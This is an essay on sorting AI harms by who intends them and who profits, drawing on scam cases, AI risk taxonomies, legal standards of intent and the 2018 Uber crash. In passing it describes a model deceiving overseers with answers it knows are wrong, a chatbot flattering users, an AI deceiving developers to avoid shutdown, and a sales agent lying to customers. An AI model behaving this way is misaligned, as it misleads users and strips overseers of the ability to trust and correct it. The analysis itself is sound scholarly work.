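# Sorting AI harms by who intends them and who profits from them

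## Earlier ways of sorting AI risks

Artificial intelligence can harm people through crime, careless products, systems that behave in ways nobody asked for, and slow changes in who holds power. Researchers, companies and lawmakers sort these harms into what they usually call a taxonomy of AI risk, because the kind of harm affects what people can do about it. Most taxonomies sort by cause. One can also sort more simply, by whether anyone intends the harm and whether anyone profits from it.

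Who intends an AI harm and who profits from it vary from case to case. In a May 2026 phone scam, the caller both intended the harm and profited from it. He told Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in Martinez, California, that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter, and played an AI clone of the daughter's voice crying for help. Arshad (2026) reports in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* that Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico before she called her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

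A chatbot that harms some of its users is harder to classify. In 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that its tests had generally looked good and that the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it, although some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, and the company withdrew the update. Families have since sued the company, alleging far more serious harms from its products. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group, announced three suits in October 2026 that accuse OpenAI of negligence over the death of a 15-year-old and over damage to users' mental health. In another suit, the subject of CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a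 mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. These are all allegations. A plaintiff can allege negligence, which means carelessness, without claiming that OpenAI wanted anyone hurt, though OpenAI does earn money from ChatGPT.

Another risk is a model that acts against its developer's wishes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a system that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong, which its human overseers fail to catch. Developers have begun to restrict what their models can access. In October 2026, after a series of incidents, OpenAI announced that its most advanced models would have no internet access during training, according to Campbell (2026) in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Harm from this kind of misbehavior can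 occur without anyone intending it, and it is hard to name anyone who gains from it.

Four kinds of case recur in arguments about AI risk. *Misuse* is a person's use of an AI system to do harm on purpose. The kidnapping call is an example that affected one family, and a hacker using an AI system to help attack a power grid would be a larger one. *Misalignment* is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not want it to have. It can happen even when a developer means well, for instance when a system learns in training to follow the letter of an instruction but defeat its purpose. The sycophantic chatbot comes closest to this kind, since OpenAI had not set out to make it flatter users, but the label doesn't account for the company's role or its reasons for releasing the product.

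In *power concentration*, a small group gains largely unchecked power over everyone else through AI. The danger may lie partly in the AI doing exactly what that group wants. In *gradual disempowerment*, people in general lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over their roles, without anyone planning it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of the field, classes both as "systemic risks", which can arise even if no single AI system behaves badly.

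The tools for dealing with these harms fall into three families. *Liability* means legal rules that make a party pay for harm it caused, and the suits against OpenAI are attempts to use it. Criminal penalties are separate because their purpose is to punish. Three people whom US prosecutors accuse of stealing about $129 million, partly by using AI to imitate chief executives' voices, face up to 20 years in prison on most of the charges, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). *Redistribution* means taxes, transfers or shared ownership that move gains from those who receive them to others, such as a tax on automation profits that funds an income for displaced workers. *Technical control* covers measures built into AI systems or into access to them: training, safeguards, access limits, containment (such as cutting a model off from the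 internet while it trains) and the ability to halt a system.

### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019, most people who wrote about AI policy divided its risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, as with faked videos or drones that carry explosives. Accidents were cases where AI systems behaved in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. To prevent misuse, people discussed reviewing AI research before publication and keeping powerful tools away from bad actors. Those concerned about accidents worked on interpretability, which helps humans understand an algorithm's behaviour, and robustness, which keeps a system from failing catastrophically in new conditions.

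Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that the categories of misuse and accident both direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Their example is the European railway network before the First World War. On one prominent reading, its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped cause a war that many of them would have preferred to avoid. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains ran as designed. Historians still argue about how much the timetables mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe admit, but the possibility is enough to show that the two categories leave out harms that involve neither misuse nor malfunction.

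To find such cases, they use a counterfactual test. They imagine changing one agent's behavior, such as by taking away a malicious user's access or making an engineer more cautious, and ask whether the level of risk would change much. If the risk drops sharply, that agent is a good place to intervene, and the misuse or accident view is useful. If it stays roughly the same, the cause lies in what social scientists call structure, the incentives and surroundings that affect everyone in the situation. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

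The same kidnapping call counts as plain misuse if the test is applied to Del Mastro's loss, but as partly structural if it is applied to the risk of such calls in general. One agent's behaviour was decisive for her loss, since she would have kept her $5,400 if the caller had changed his mind that morning. But one caller hardly affects the general risk. Arshad cites a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance which estimated that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion in total to scams in 2025; 12% of the scams in the survey involved AI or a deepfake. Consumer Reports assessed six popular voice-cloning products in March 2025 and found that four had no technical means of confirming that the speaker had agreed; the user simply ticked a box. Requiring all such companies to check for consent might well lower the risk more than arresting any one fraudster.

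AI and structure influence each other. AI can change the situation people are in. Suppose it let one state track another's missiles and submarines so closely that the other could no longer count on striking back after an attack. Even a purely defensive government would then feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, and the war that followed might not involve any AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also mention monopolies, the displacement of workers and the loss of privacy. Existing pressures also shape how people build and use AI, as with the Uber engineers who had switched off a self-driving car's emergency brake before its fatal crash in 2018. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can relieve such pressures through regulation and liability. No authority can do this between countries, and a military that fears a rival's faster machines may accept accident risks it would otherwise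 refuse.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats "structural" mainly as a way of looking at any risk rather than as a kind of risk. On that reading, asking what share of AI risk is structural makes no sense, because almost any accident or misuse has incentives somewhere behind it. Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, instead turned the 2019 test into a definition. They define structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, and that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. Their other categories are misuse, misalignment and mistakes. These divide the older accident category into misalignment, where the AI system knew it was causing harm, and mistakes, where it did not. They group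 risks partly by who has bad intent, because the measures that stop a bad human differ from those that stop a bad AI. They propose to counter misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands, and misalignment by improving oversight in training and treating the finished system like an employee who is not fully trusted.

They leave structural risks out of the paper's scope, reasoning that each tends to need its own approach and often new norms or institutions. Others have done much the same. The list of risks in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, was not designed to cover them, and *How are AI agents used?* (2026) calls the structural risks of AI agents mostly theoretical so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does include "systemic risks" alongside misuse and malfunctions, and warns that its categories overlap and do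 not cover everything.

Power concentration and gradual disempowerment are usually placed in this last category, where the remedies are least developed. Power concentration fits poorly there, because Grey and Segerie describe systemic risks as threats that "no single actor intended", yet a small group can seize power on purpose. The sources collected in *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database from MIT, differ on whether the centralisation of power is intentional.

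### Whose actions, and were they deliberate?

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) set out to build a taxonomy of society-scale harms with no gaps. They sort harms by whose actions led to them, whether the actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. The method comes from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to make sure they have covered every way a machine can fail. Each branching point in the tree is a yes-or-no question, so every case falls into one of six categories.

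The first branch of the tree depends on whether any unified group, such as a company or a military, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, the harm is Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility". This happened in the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. Critch and Russell add a hypothetical example in which employers use a freely available program to predict which applicants are likely to be arrested. People with low scores cannot find work, and some of them turn to theft. The police use the same program to choose suspects, and news of the arrests feeds back into the predictions. Their "production web", a story about automated companies that trade among themselves until they no longer serve people, is also Type 1. Roman Yampolskiy's earlier taxonomy, from 2015,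 did not cover such cases because it was based on the assumption that a system's creators share one intention.

Where a unified group does exist, the type of harm depends on what its members expected and intended. If they expected no major effect on society, the harm is "bigger than expected" (Type 2), as when a company generates artificial hate speech to train a filter and the text leaks. If they expected a major effect but no substantial danger, it is "worse than expected" (Type 3), as in the story of an email assistant that learns from the suggestions users accept. Users often accept suggestions that make them nervous about their correspondents, so the assistant produces more of them, and years pass before anyone notices how distrustful people have become. If the creators anticipated a substantial risk but did not intend harm, the type is "willful indifference" (Type 4). If they intended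 harm, it is state weaponization (Type 6) when they acted for a government and criminal weaponization (Type 5) when they did not.

Profit first comes up in the type called willful indifference, where creators pursuing a main goal "like profit or influence" knowingly allow their technology to cause pollution, mental illness, misinformation or other widespread harm as a side effect. In *TASRA*'s story about this type, X-corp runs an automated system that tries out variations of its product to attract more users. The system finds that growth is fastest when users create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but it never seems convenient to change such a profitable strategy. One of them brings in an outside auditor, who cannot understand the opaque testing system and finds no fault. No regulation requires X-corp to make the system intelligible,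 and the company continues to grow and harm its users.

Much like the email assistant, the software in this story learns to make people's relations worse because that keeps them using the product. The two types differ in what the creators know, so a company can move from Type 3 to Type 4 without changing its code, by receiving a warning and carrying on. The tree's test is whether the creators anticipated a substantial risk to society. A few testers' feeling that GPT-4o was slightly off falls well short of that. Reports of serious harm to users would come much closer, if a company received them and left the product unchanged.

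The remedies Critch and Russell discuss depend on the type of harm. For harm a company did not foresee, they discuss better ways to build systems that benefit their users. For harm to which a company is indifferent, they regard the challenge as mainly social, to be met with professional codes, regulators, and a duty on large technology companies to track how they affect their users' well-being. Interpretability research also helps, because a company has less opportunity to ignore the harm when its systems can be inspected.

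The tree in *TASRA* does not sort harms by who profits. Profit appears only as one motive an indifferent creator might have, and a laboratory that ignored the same danger for scientific fame would be classified the same way. A swindler who builds an AI tool to steal and a terrorist who builds one to kill are both Type 5, though only the swindler is after money. The questions also concern creators, which makes ordinary fraud hard to classify. If Del Mastro's caller used a commercial cloning product, the people who built it presumably did not intend to rob anyone, and a strict reading of the tree would put a wave of such fraud in Type 2, 3 or 4, depending on what the builders expected. Yet the discussion of criminal weaponization in *TASRA* plainly covers technology that other people misuse, such as a delivery drone that someone converts to carry explosives.

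Critch and Russell argue that a taxonomy is useful only to the extent that it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions, so they do not defend their tree on the grounds that it is complete. They give the example of sorting AI harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which would put every harm in exactly one of two categories and teach nobody anything. Two yes-or-no questions about intention and profit are also exhaustive, since every harm must fall under one of the four combinations of answers. They are worth asking only if they reveal harms that people would otherwise overlook or help someone choose between a lawsuit, a tax and a safeguard.

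## What it means to intend a harm

An *intended harm* is a harm that is someone's goal or their chosen means to a goal. The failure test for intent is whether their plan would have failed if the harm had not occurred. The man who telephoned Deborah Del Mastro intended both her terror and the loss of her money. Terror made her pay, and without her money the scam would have failed. He may even have felt sorry for her, but the test concerns only what his plan required.

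Other harms from the call didn't help him. If he expected Del Mastro to sleep badly for months afterwards, that was a *foreseen side effect*, a harm that someone expects their actions to cause but that serves no purpose in their plan. The scam would have worked just as well if she had slept soundly afterwards.

The failure test's answer can depend on how one describes the harm, a well-known weakness. The caller might protest that he only needed $5,400 to reach Mexico, and that Del Mastro's loss was incidental. The philosopher Philippa Foot illustrated this problem in 1967 with a story about a fat man who gets stuck in the mouth of a cave while the water rises behind him. If the people trapped inside blow him up with dynamite, they can hardly say that they meant only to blast him into small pieces and that his death was a side effect. Some results are too close to the means to be separated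 from them. Philosophers have never agreed on how close a result must be to count as intended, but the loss is clearly close enough when money moves from one person's account to another's.

### From purpose to negligence

Many US states have borrowed from the Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962. The code distinguishes four mental states. A person acts *purposely* if they consciously aim to cause a result, and *knowingly* if they are practically certain that they will cause it. They act *recklessly* if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and *negligently* if they are unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave.

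Suppose a companion chatbot leads some of its users to withdraw from their friends. If a hostile government released it to isolate a rival country's teenagers, isolation would be the goal. If a company trained it to talk people out of seeing their friends, because lonely subscribers renew, isolation would be a means. The government and the company would both be acting purposely, and both plans would fail if the users kept their friends.

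Now suppose the company trains the chatbot to be warm because people like warmth, and its own data make it virtually certain that several thousand users will withdraw. It would sell just as many subscriptions if they didn't. The company harms them knowingly, but as a side effect. If an employee has warned of a serious risk and the managers release the product without looking into it, they are reckless. If they never thought of the danger, but any competent developer would have, they are negligent. If no reasonable developer could have foreseen it, nobody is at fault.

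Under the failure test, only the people who acted purposely intended the harm. Courts often draw the line elsewhere. Under the Model Penal Code, killing someone knowingly is murder, just as killing purposely is. In US tort law, the law of civil wrongs, the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts treats a consequence as intended if the person wanted it or knew it was substantially certain to follow. By that definition, the company with the damning data might count as an intentional wrongdoer. But the Restatement's commentary would limit the rule to harms that threaten a particular victim or a small group in one area. Otherwise, every railway company would intend the deaths it can predict from its own statistics. Harms from a chatbot with millions of users look more like those deaths than like harms to a small local group.

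Philosophers draw a similar distinction. Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the Injustice in Structural Injustice?*, summarises Michael Bratman's view that someone who foresees an unwanted side effect and goes ahead can bring it about intentionally without intending it. Bratman's example is a runner who expects a marathon to wear down his shoes. He may wear them down intentionally, especially if they are precious to him and he hesitated, but he did not set out to do so.

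Bratman also explains that people who intend something look for ways to achieve it, adjust when events go off course, and avoid other plans that would get in the way. He imagines two bomber pilots who both expect to kill the children in a school. One wants their deaths to break the enemy's morale, and the other wants to destroy the munitions factory next door. If the school emptied the night before, the first pilot would need a new target, while the second would fly as planned. Investigators could apply the same test to the chatbot company. If an update left users with more friends, a company that had relied on their loneliness would see renewals fall and try to reverse the change, but one that had merely foreseen the loneliness would have no reason to.

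### Working it out with numbers

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) defines a version of this idea mathematically, using causal models. A causal model is a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on others, so one can set a variable to a chosen value and calculate what would follow.

To find out whether an agent chose an action *a* in order to affect an outcome *O*, work out the value *o* that *O* takes when the agent does *a*. Then hold *O* at *o* whatever the agent does, and compare the agent's expected payoffs, written *U*. The agent intended to affect *O* if some alternative action *b* would now have been at least as good:

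*U*(*b*, with *O* held at *o*) ≥ *U*(*a*)

The idea is that if the agent could have had the outcome without doing *a*, and would then have had no reason to prefer *a*, the agent chose *a* for the sake of that outcome. The full definition also covers agents who act for several outcomes at once, and agents who are unsure what their action will cause.

Suppose a company can release either a flattering chatbot or a plain one. The flattering version earns 100 but leaves some users isolated, and that isolation costs the company 5 in complaints. The plain version earns 60 and isolates nobody. The company releases the flattering version because it expects to net 95 rather than 60.

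Suppose first that people pay more simply because they enjoy the flattery. If users end up isolated whichever version the company releases, the flattering version still yields 95 and the plain one yields 60 − 5 = 55. The company would still choose flattery, so it did not choose it for the sake of isolation. If instead both versions bring in revenue of 100 and only the flattering one isolates users, the plain version yields 100 and the flattering one 95. The company would then choose the plain version, so it chose flattery for the revenue.

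Now suppose that the extra 40 comes from the isolation itself, because lonely people use the chatbot more. The flattering version still yields 95 and the plain one 60. But with isolation held fixed, the plain version also earns the extra 40 and yields 100 − 5 = 95, the same as the flattering one. The company's only reason to prefer flattery was that it isolates people, so the company intended the isolation as a means to revenue.

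In both cases the company makes the same choice, earns the same money and harms the same users. An outsider who knew only those facts could not tell whether the harm was intended or a side effect. They would also have to know how the harm and the money were connected, and what the company believed about the connection, because the definition uses the agent's own equations and probabilities. Internal research and emails are therefore better evidence of intention than the harm itself or the company's financial accounts.

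### How people judge intention

Most people who classify AI harms have no such model and rely on their ordinary sense of the word. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe tested that sense on 78 people in a Manhattan park. Some read a story in which a company's vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants as much profit as possible, and that they should start the programme. The rest read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

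The chairman has the same plan in both stories, and affecting the environment is not part of it. Yet 82% of those who read about the harm said that he had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the benefit said that he had helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar gap with a story about a lieutenant who sends soldiers to take a hill.

Klein and colleagues repeated Knobe's experiment with nearly 8,000 people for *Many Labs 2* (2018), a large replication project, and found an even bigger difference than he had. Legal training does not seem to remove the effect. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017) surveyed professional judges, who were also more inclined to call a side effect intentional when it was bad, and more so the worse it was.

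Psychologists disagree about what the answers mean. Guglielmo and Malle (2010) suspected that people who had to choose between "intentionally" and "not intentionally" were picking the option that didn't excuse the chairman. When they offered several descriptions of what he had done, including that he had harmed the environment *knowingly*, few people chose "intentionally". On this account, people understand the distinction but couldn't express it with only two options. The practical risk for anyone sorting AI harms is much the same on either account. Coders who must choose between "intentional" and "unintentional" may mark a harm as intentional because it is terrible or because the company behaved badly.

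Some datasets label every incident as either intentional or unintentional. *RiskNet* (2026), a collection of AI incidents taken from the news, is one example. Databases with more options, such as the MIT project's, have their own difficulties.

### The MIT repository's codes

The March 2026 version of *The AI risk repository* contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Its coders mark a risk as intentional if it occurs "due to an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", as unintentional if the outcome is unexpected, and as "other" if the source does not make the intention clear.

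Under these definitions, an expected side effect counts as intentional. A company that knows its warm chatbot will isolate people would get the same code as a company that isolates them for money. Earlier in the project, the researchers had listed side effects as unintentional, along with mistakes. Two coders then pointed out that the definitions were underspecified, and the team rewrote them.

The codes work well where intention is part of what the category means. Of the risks under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, 82% are intentional and 1% unintentional. But the risks under "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" are split almost evenly among intentional (35%), unintentional (33%) and other (31%).

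Vague sources explain part of this. The coders recorded each risk as its source presented it and tried not to infer intentions, so a document that merely warned of "concentration of power" would end up under "other". But vagueness can explain only the 31% of risks coded that way. The rest split almost evenly between intentional and unintentional. The category itself is probably much of the problem, because it includes both a group that seizes control through AI and a market in which rich countries happen to benefit most. It is also hard to say whose expectations should count when thousands of people contribute to a result. Even among the risks that the sources blame on human decisions, which make up 69% of the category, only about half are intentional.

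The percentages have also changed since an earlier version of the repository, which covered 777 risks from 43 documents. In that version, 48% of the power risks were classed as intentional, 24% as unintentional and 28% as other. The definitions stayed the same while the collection grew, so the change presumably reflects what the newer documents emphasise. Judging from the rounded percentages, the category had about 25 entries then and has about 50 now, so a handful of documents can shift the result. The percentages therefore describe how people write about power concentration and are weak evidence of how often anyone would intend it.

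Nobody has tested whether independent users would code the same risks in the same way. A single reviewer coded each risk, though the team discussed some of them. Consistency matters more now that people also use the codes for harms that have already happened. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the AI Incident Tracker sorts incidents by these codes. They also note that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, which is why the AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies side by side.

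### Is a known side effect an accident?

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects to sorting existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) into accidents and misuse. He thinks "accident" wrongly suggests that the danger is unpredictable, when it is obvious and people have failed to take it seriously. "Misuse" suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world, and he thinks almost nobody wants that. He considers it much more likely that fairly selfish people will accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves.

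In the discussion below the post, the researcher Steven Byrnes asked what to call it if an AI system killed everyone and the people who had turned it on didn't want that. Krueger answered that "a known side-effect is not an accident". Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper on AGI safety, disagreed that "accident" was the wrong word. He pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" was the word that sounded as if no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Byrnes added the example of Three Mile Island, the nuclear power station that had a partial meltdown in 1979. The presidential commission that followed had "accident" in its name, and its report assigned plenty of blame.

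Krueger granted that Shah had a point. He still worried that the word makes people think developers only need to be more careful, and leads them to overlook the incentives that reward carelessness.

Shah and Byrnes seem right about ordinary English. But Krueger's complaint holds whatever word we use, because a single label for every unintended harm covers the company that knew of the risk, the company that ignored a warning and the company that could not have known. Calling a harm "unintended" should therefore imply nothing about blame. Krueger's remark about selfish people also suggests that intention leaves out who gains. Such people do not need the disaster for their plans and would prefer to avoid it, but they gain from the activity that risks it.

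### Companies and AI systems

Companies and governments make many of the decisions that matter for AI, and an organisation has no single mind to examine. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can still have aims of its own if its procedures reliably form aims and lead it to act on them. One can then apply the failure test to the organisation's plans, as they appear in its targets, budgets and bonus schemes, and to how it reacts when a harm diminishes.

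Courts have been more willing to add up what a company's employees knew than to piece together an intention that no single employee had. In 1987, a US appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The court allowed the jury to combine what different employees knew, so that a company could not avoid liability by dividing its knowledge among departments.

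X-corp, the imaginary company in *TASRA* whose software made users cause problems for one another, is a difficult case. Critch and Russell class it as willful indifference. That is clearly right at first, since no person chose the strategy. But the company's growth came from the users' problems. If the managers learned this and kept the strategy in order to grow, the harm would have become their chosen means. If they knew only that some users were unhappy, it would have remained a side effect. Bufacchi finds a similar gap in the philosophy of injustice, where Maeve McKeown's idea of "deliberate" structural injustice depends on an account of intention that she does not give.

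Several groups can also jointly cause a harm that none of them intends. Byrnes imagines a war in which each country orders its AI systems to win, even if that means killing people on the other side, and together the systems kill everyone. The generals intended many of the deaths, but none of them intended extinction.

If an AI system counts as someone who can intend things, much misalignment becomes intended harm. The MIT coders mark 52% of the risks from AI systems pursuing their own goals as intentional, and in nearly all of those the AI is the one with the intention. A system that deceives its developers to avoid being switched off would get the same intention code as a fraudster. It is clearer to count only the intentions of people and organisations and to note an AI system's aims separately, which makes misalignment unintended by definition.

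An AI system's aims can still be studied. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward and colleagues adapted the causal definition of intention to machine-learning systems and used it to infer the systems' intentions from their behaviour. Roughly, they look at whether a system would still have reason to act as it did if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. Researchers can run a model through the same situation many times and change one detail, which they cannot do with a company's chairman. To use this method, they do not need to settle whether the model has experiences or understands what it is doing.

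Lawyers disagree about whether courts should ask such questions. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) note that criminal law, copyright and free speech law often make liability depend on what someone intended. They argue that the AI agents of 2024 did not have intentions in the way that humans do, so a business might escape liability by giving a person's work to an AI agent. They propose that courts use objective standards that do not depend on anyone's state of mind, such as whether someone took reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin stress that the responsible parties would be human beings, since the programs are not responsible actors.

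In United States defamation law, for example, a public figure who sues over a false statement must show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. When a chatbot invents a criminal record for a senator, it is hard to say what the chatbot "knew", but easier to decide whether the company took reasonable precautions against such inventions.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that courts should sometimes treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. They cite experiments in which AI agents held on to goals and developed strategies of their own. They also list factors that a court could weigh for a particular legal purpose without having to make the system a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a legal fiction with a similar aim, to help courts trace culpability in systems that act with great independence.

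A purely objective approach can miss a difference that matters for prevention. An AI sales agent might tell a customer something false because it misread the catalogue, or because false promises close more sales. The false statement and the customer's loss could be identical in both cases, but a better catalogue would fix only the misreading. Ayres and Balkin could answer that a company must take more care if it knows its agent lies to close sales than if its agent misreads, so evidence about the system's aims still matters when a court decides what was reasonable.

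That answer works better in civil cases than in criminal ones. Fraud requires someone who meant to deceive. If the sales agent began lying on its own and its owner was merely careless, a prosecutor may have nobody to charge with fraud unless lawmakers change the offence or courts attribute the agent's aim to its owner.

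## What it means to profit from a harm

If an AI sales agent lies to customers, its owner may never have meant to deceive anyone but still receives the money from the extra sales. Profit therefore needs a separate test from intent. "Profit" can refer to three different amounts, and people who disagree about whether a company profits from harm often mean different ones.

The *gain from the harm* is what a party would lose if the harm vanished at no cost and the activity that causes it went on unchanged. For the owner of the sales agent, it is the income from sales made only because the agent lied. The *gain from the activity* is what a party would lose, apart from any gain from the harm, if the activity did not take place. For the same owner, it is the income from honest sales. The *saved precaution* is the money, time or advantage a party keeps by not taking steps that would prevent the harm,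 such as paying someone to check what the agent tells people.

Each amount is a difference between two situations. Write *V*(actual) for how well off the party is as things stand, and *V*(free) for how well off it would be if the harm vanished at no cost. *V*(none) is its position without the activity, and *V*(paid) its position if it carried on but paid to prevent the harm. Then:

gain from the harm = *V*(actual) − *V*(free)

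gain from the activity = *V*(free) − *V*(none)

saved precaution = *V*(free) − *V*(paid)

In an invented example, a scam caller spends $200 on software and phone numbers and gets $5,000 from his victim, leaving him $4,800 ahead. If he made the same call but she lost nothing, he would be $200 down. His gain from the harm is therefore $5,000, and his gain from the activity is minus $200, because the call has no other value to him. He could prevent the loss by hanging up before she paid. That would cost him nothing except the $5,000, so his saved precaution is zero.

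The invented figures for the chatbot company are the same as before, now in millions of dollars a year. The flattering version brings in 100 but loses 5 to complaints about isolation, leaving 95, and the plain version brings in 60. If users pay more simply because they enjoy flattery, the company would have 100 if the isolation vanished, and 60 if it prevented the isolation by switching to the plain version. The harm therefore costs the company 5, and not preventing it saves 40. If the extra 40 comes instead from lonely people using the chatbot more, the flattering version would bring in only 60 without the isolation, the same as the plain one. The company then gains 35 from the harm and saves nothing on precautions.

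| Invented case | Gain from the harm | Gain from the activity | Saved precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam caller (dollars) | 5,000 | −200 | 0 |
| Chatbot whose users enjoy flattery (millions) | −5 | 100 | 40 |
| Chatbot whose lonely users pay more (millions) | 35 | 60 | 0 |

In both chatbot cases, the company earns 95 and would lose 35 by switching to the plain version, so it has the same financial reason to fight a rule requiring the switch. But if someone invented a free patch that stopped the flattering version from isolating people, a company whose users just enjoy flattery would install it and gain 5, while a company that makes its money from lonely users would lose 35 by installing it.

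The answers also depend on which party one considers. The firm that sold the caller his voice-cloning software might lose only a few subscriptions if fraud disappeared, but it saves money every month by not checking whether people have agreed to have their voices copied.

### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross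 the car's path.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second before braking, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard if hard braking could no longer prevent the collision. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Volvo had fitted its own automatic braking system, but Uber's set-up switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

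Uber gained nothing from Herzberg's death. It suspended its tests, closed its Tempe operation and settled with her family. But it had saved on precautions before the crash. Uber and Volvo told investigators that their systems were incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Within nine months of the crash, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority.

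Uber had also saved on staff by cutting the crew of each test car from two people to one in the autumn of 2017, which let it put more cars on the road. According to Business Insider, its total test mileage rose from one million in September 2017 to over three million by the time of the crash. Business Insider also reported that some employees had warned managers that a person alone might stop paying attention.

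The motive for turning off the brakes is less certain. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that engineers feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who might close the unit. They quote an investigation by Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees. In November 2017, a product document called for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a planned demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard. They said the reason was safety, because sudden moves could cause a crash if other drivers weren't paying attention. One employee observed that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. Fortune (2018) reported that Uber told investigators it had disabled Volvo's system to "reduce the potential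 for erratic behavior".

The dates suggest, but don't prove, that the engineers' stated reason was a pretence. By skipping precautions, Uber avoided engineering work, a second wage and some jerky rides, whether its engineers were trying to please the boss or prevent rear-end collisions. After the crash, it removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although by then its cars were driving at no more than 25 miles per hour, down from 45.

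The precautions Uber skipped were also only part of the cause. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the inattention of the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, whose phone was streaming a television show. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Newsday (2023) reported that Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

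### Whose gain, and compared with what?

Uber was also far behind its main rival, Waymo. Uber's cars could go about 13 miles before a person had to intervene, compared with nearly 5,600 for Waymo's, according to a New York Times investigation described by Cheddar. A company in that position may care more about catching up than about saving money.

Gains in relative position differ from gains in money because they cancel out when rivals make them too. Suppose two rivals can each skip a month of safety testing. If only one skips it, that company moves a month ahead. If both skip it, neither gains any ground, but each would fall a month behind by going back to testing alone. Each company therefore still benefits from skipping the tests while its rival does, but that benefit would vanish if both were made to test. Any claim that a company gains by cutting corners has to specify whether its rivals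 are cutting them too.

The gains people expect can also differ greatly from those they get. The chief executive's demonstration ride never took place on public roads. Efrati reports in *Infighting, 'Busywork,' Missed Warnings* that after five years and $2.5 billion, Uber was nowhere near having a car that could drive reliably for any length of time. Hardly anyone profited in the end, but the people who made the decisions could not see that result in advance. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would remove a 1% chance of an accident that costs the company $50 million. Skipping it leaves the company half a million dollars ahead on average, but $49 million behind if the accident happens. The expected gain explains why a company took the risk, while the result determines how much money there is to recover afterwards.

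If competition forces prices down, much of what the company saves by leaving out a precaution goes to its customers. When a precaution would have added 50 cents a month to the price of a subscription, each customer saves $6 a year, which few would notice, but 100 million customers together save $600 million a year. Customers do profit, then, but it would be misleading to treat each of them like the scam caller, because none of them could have prevented the harm by cancelling a subscription.

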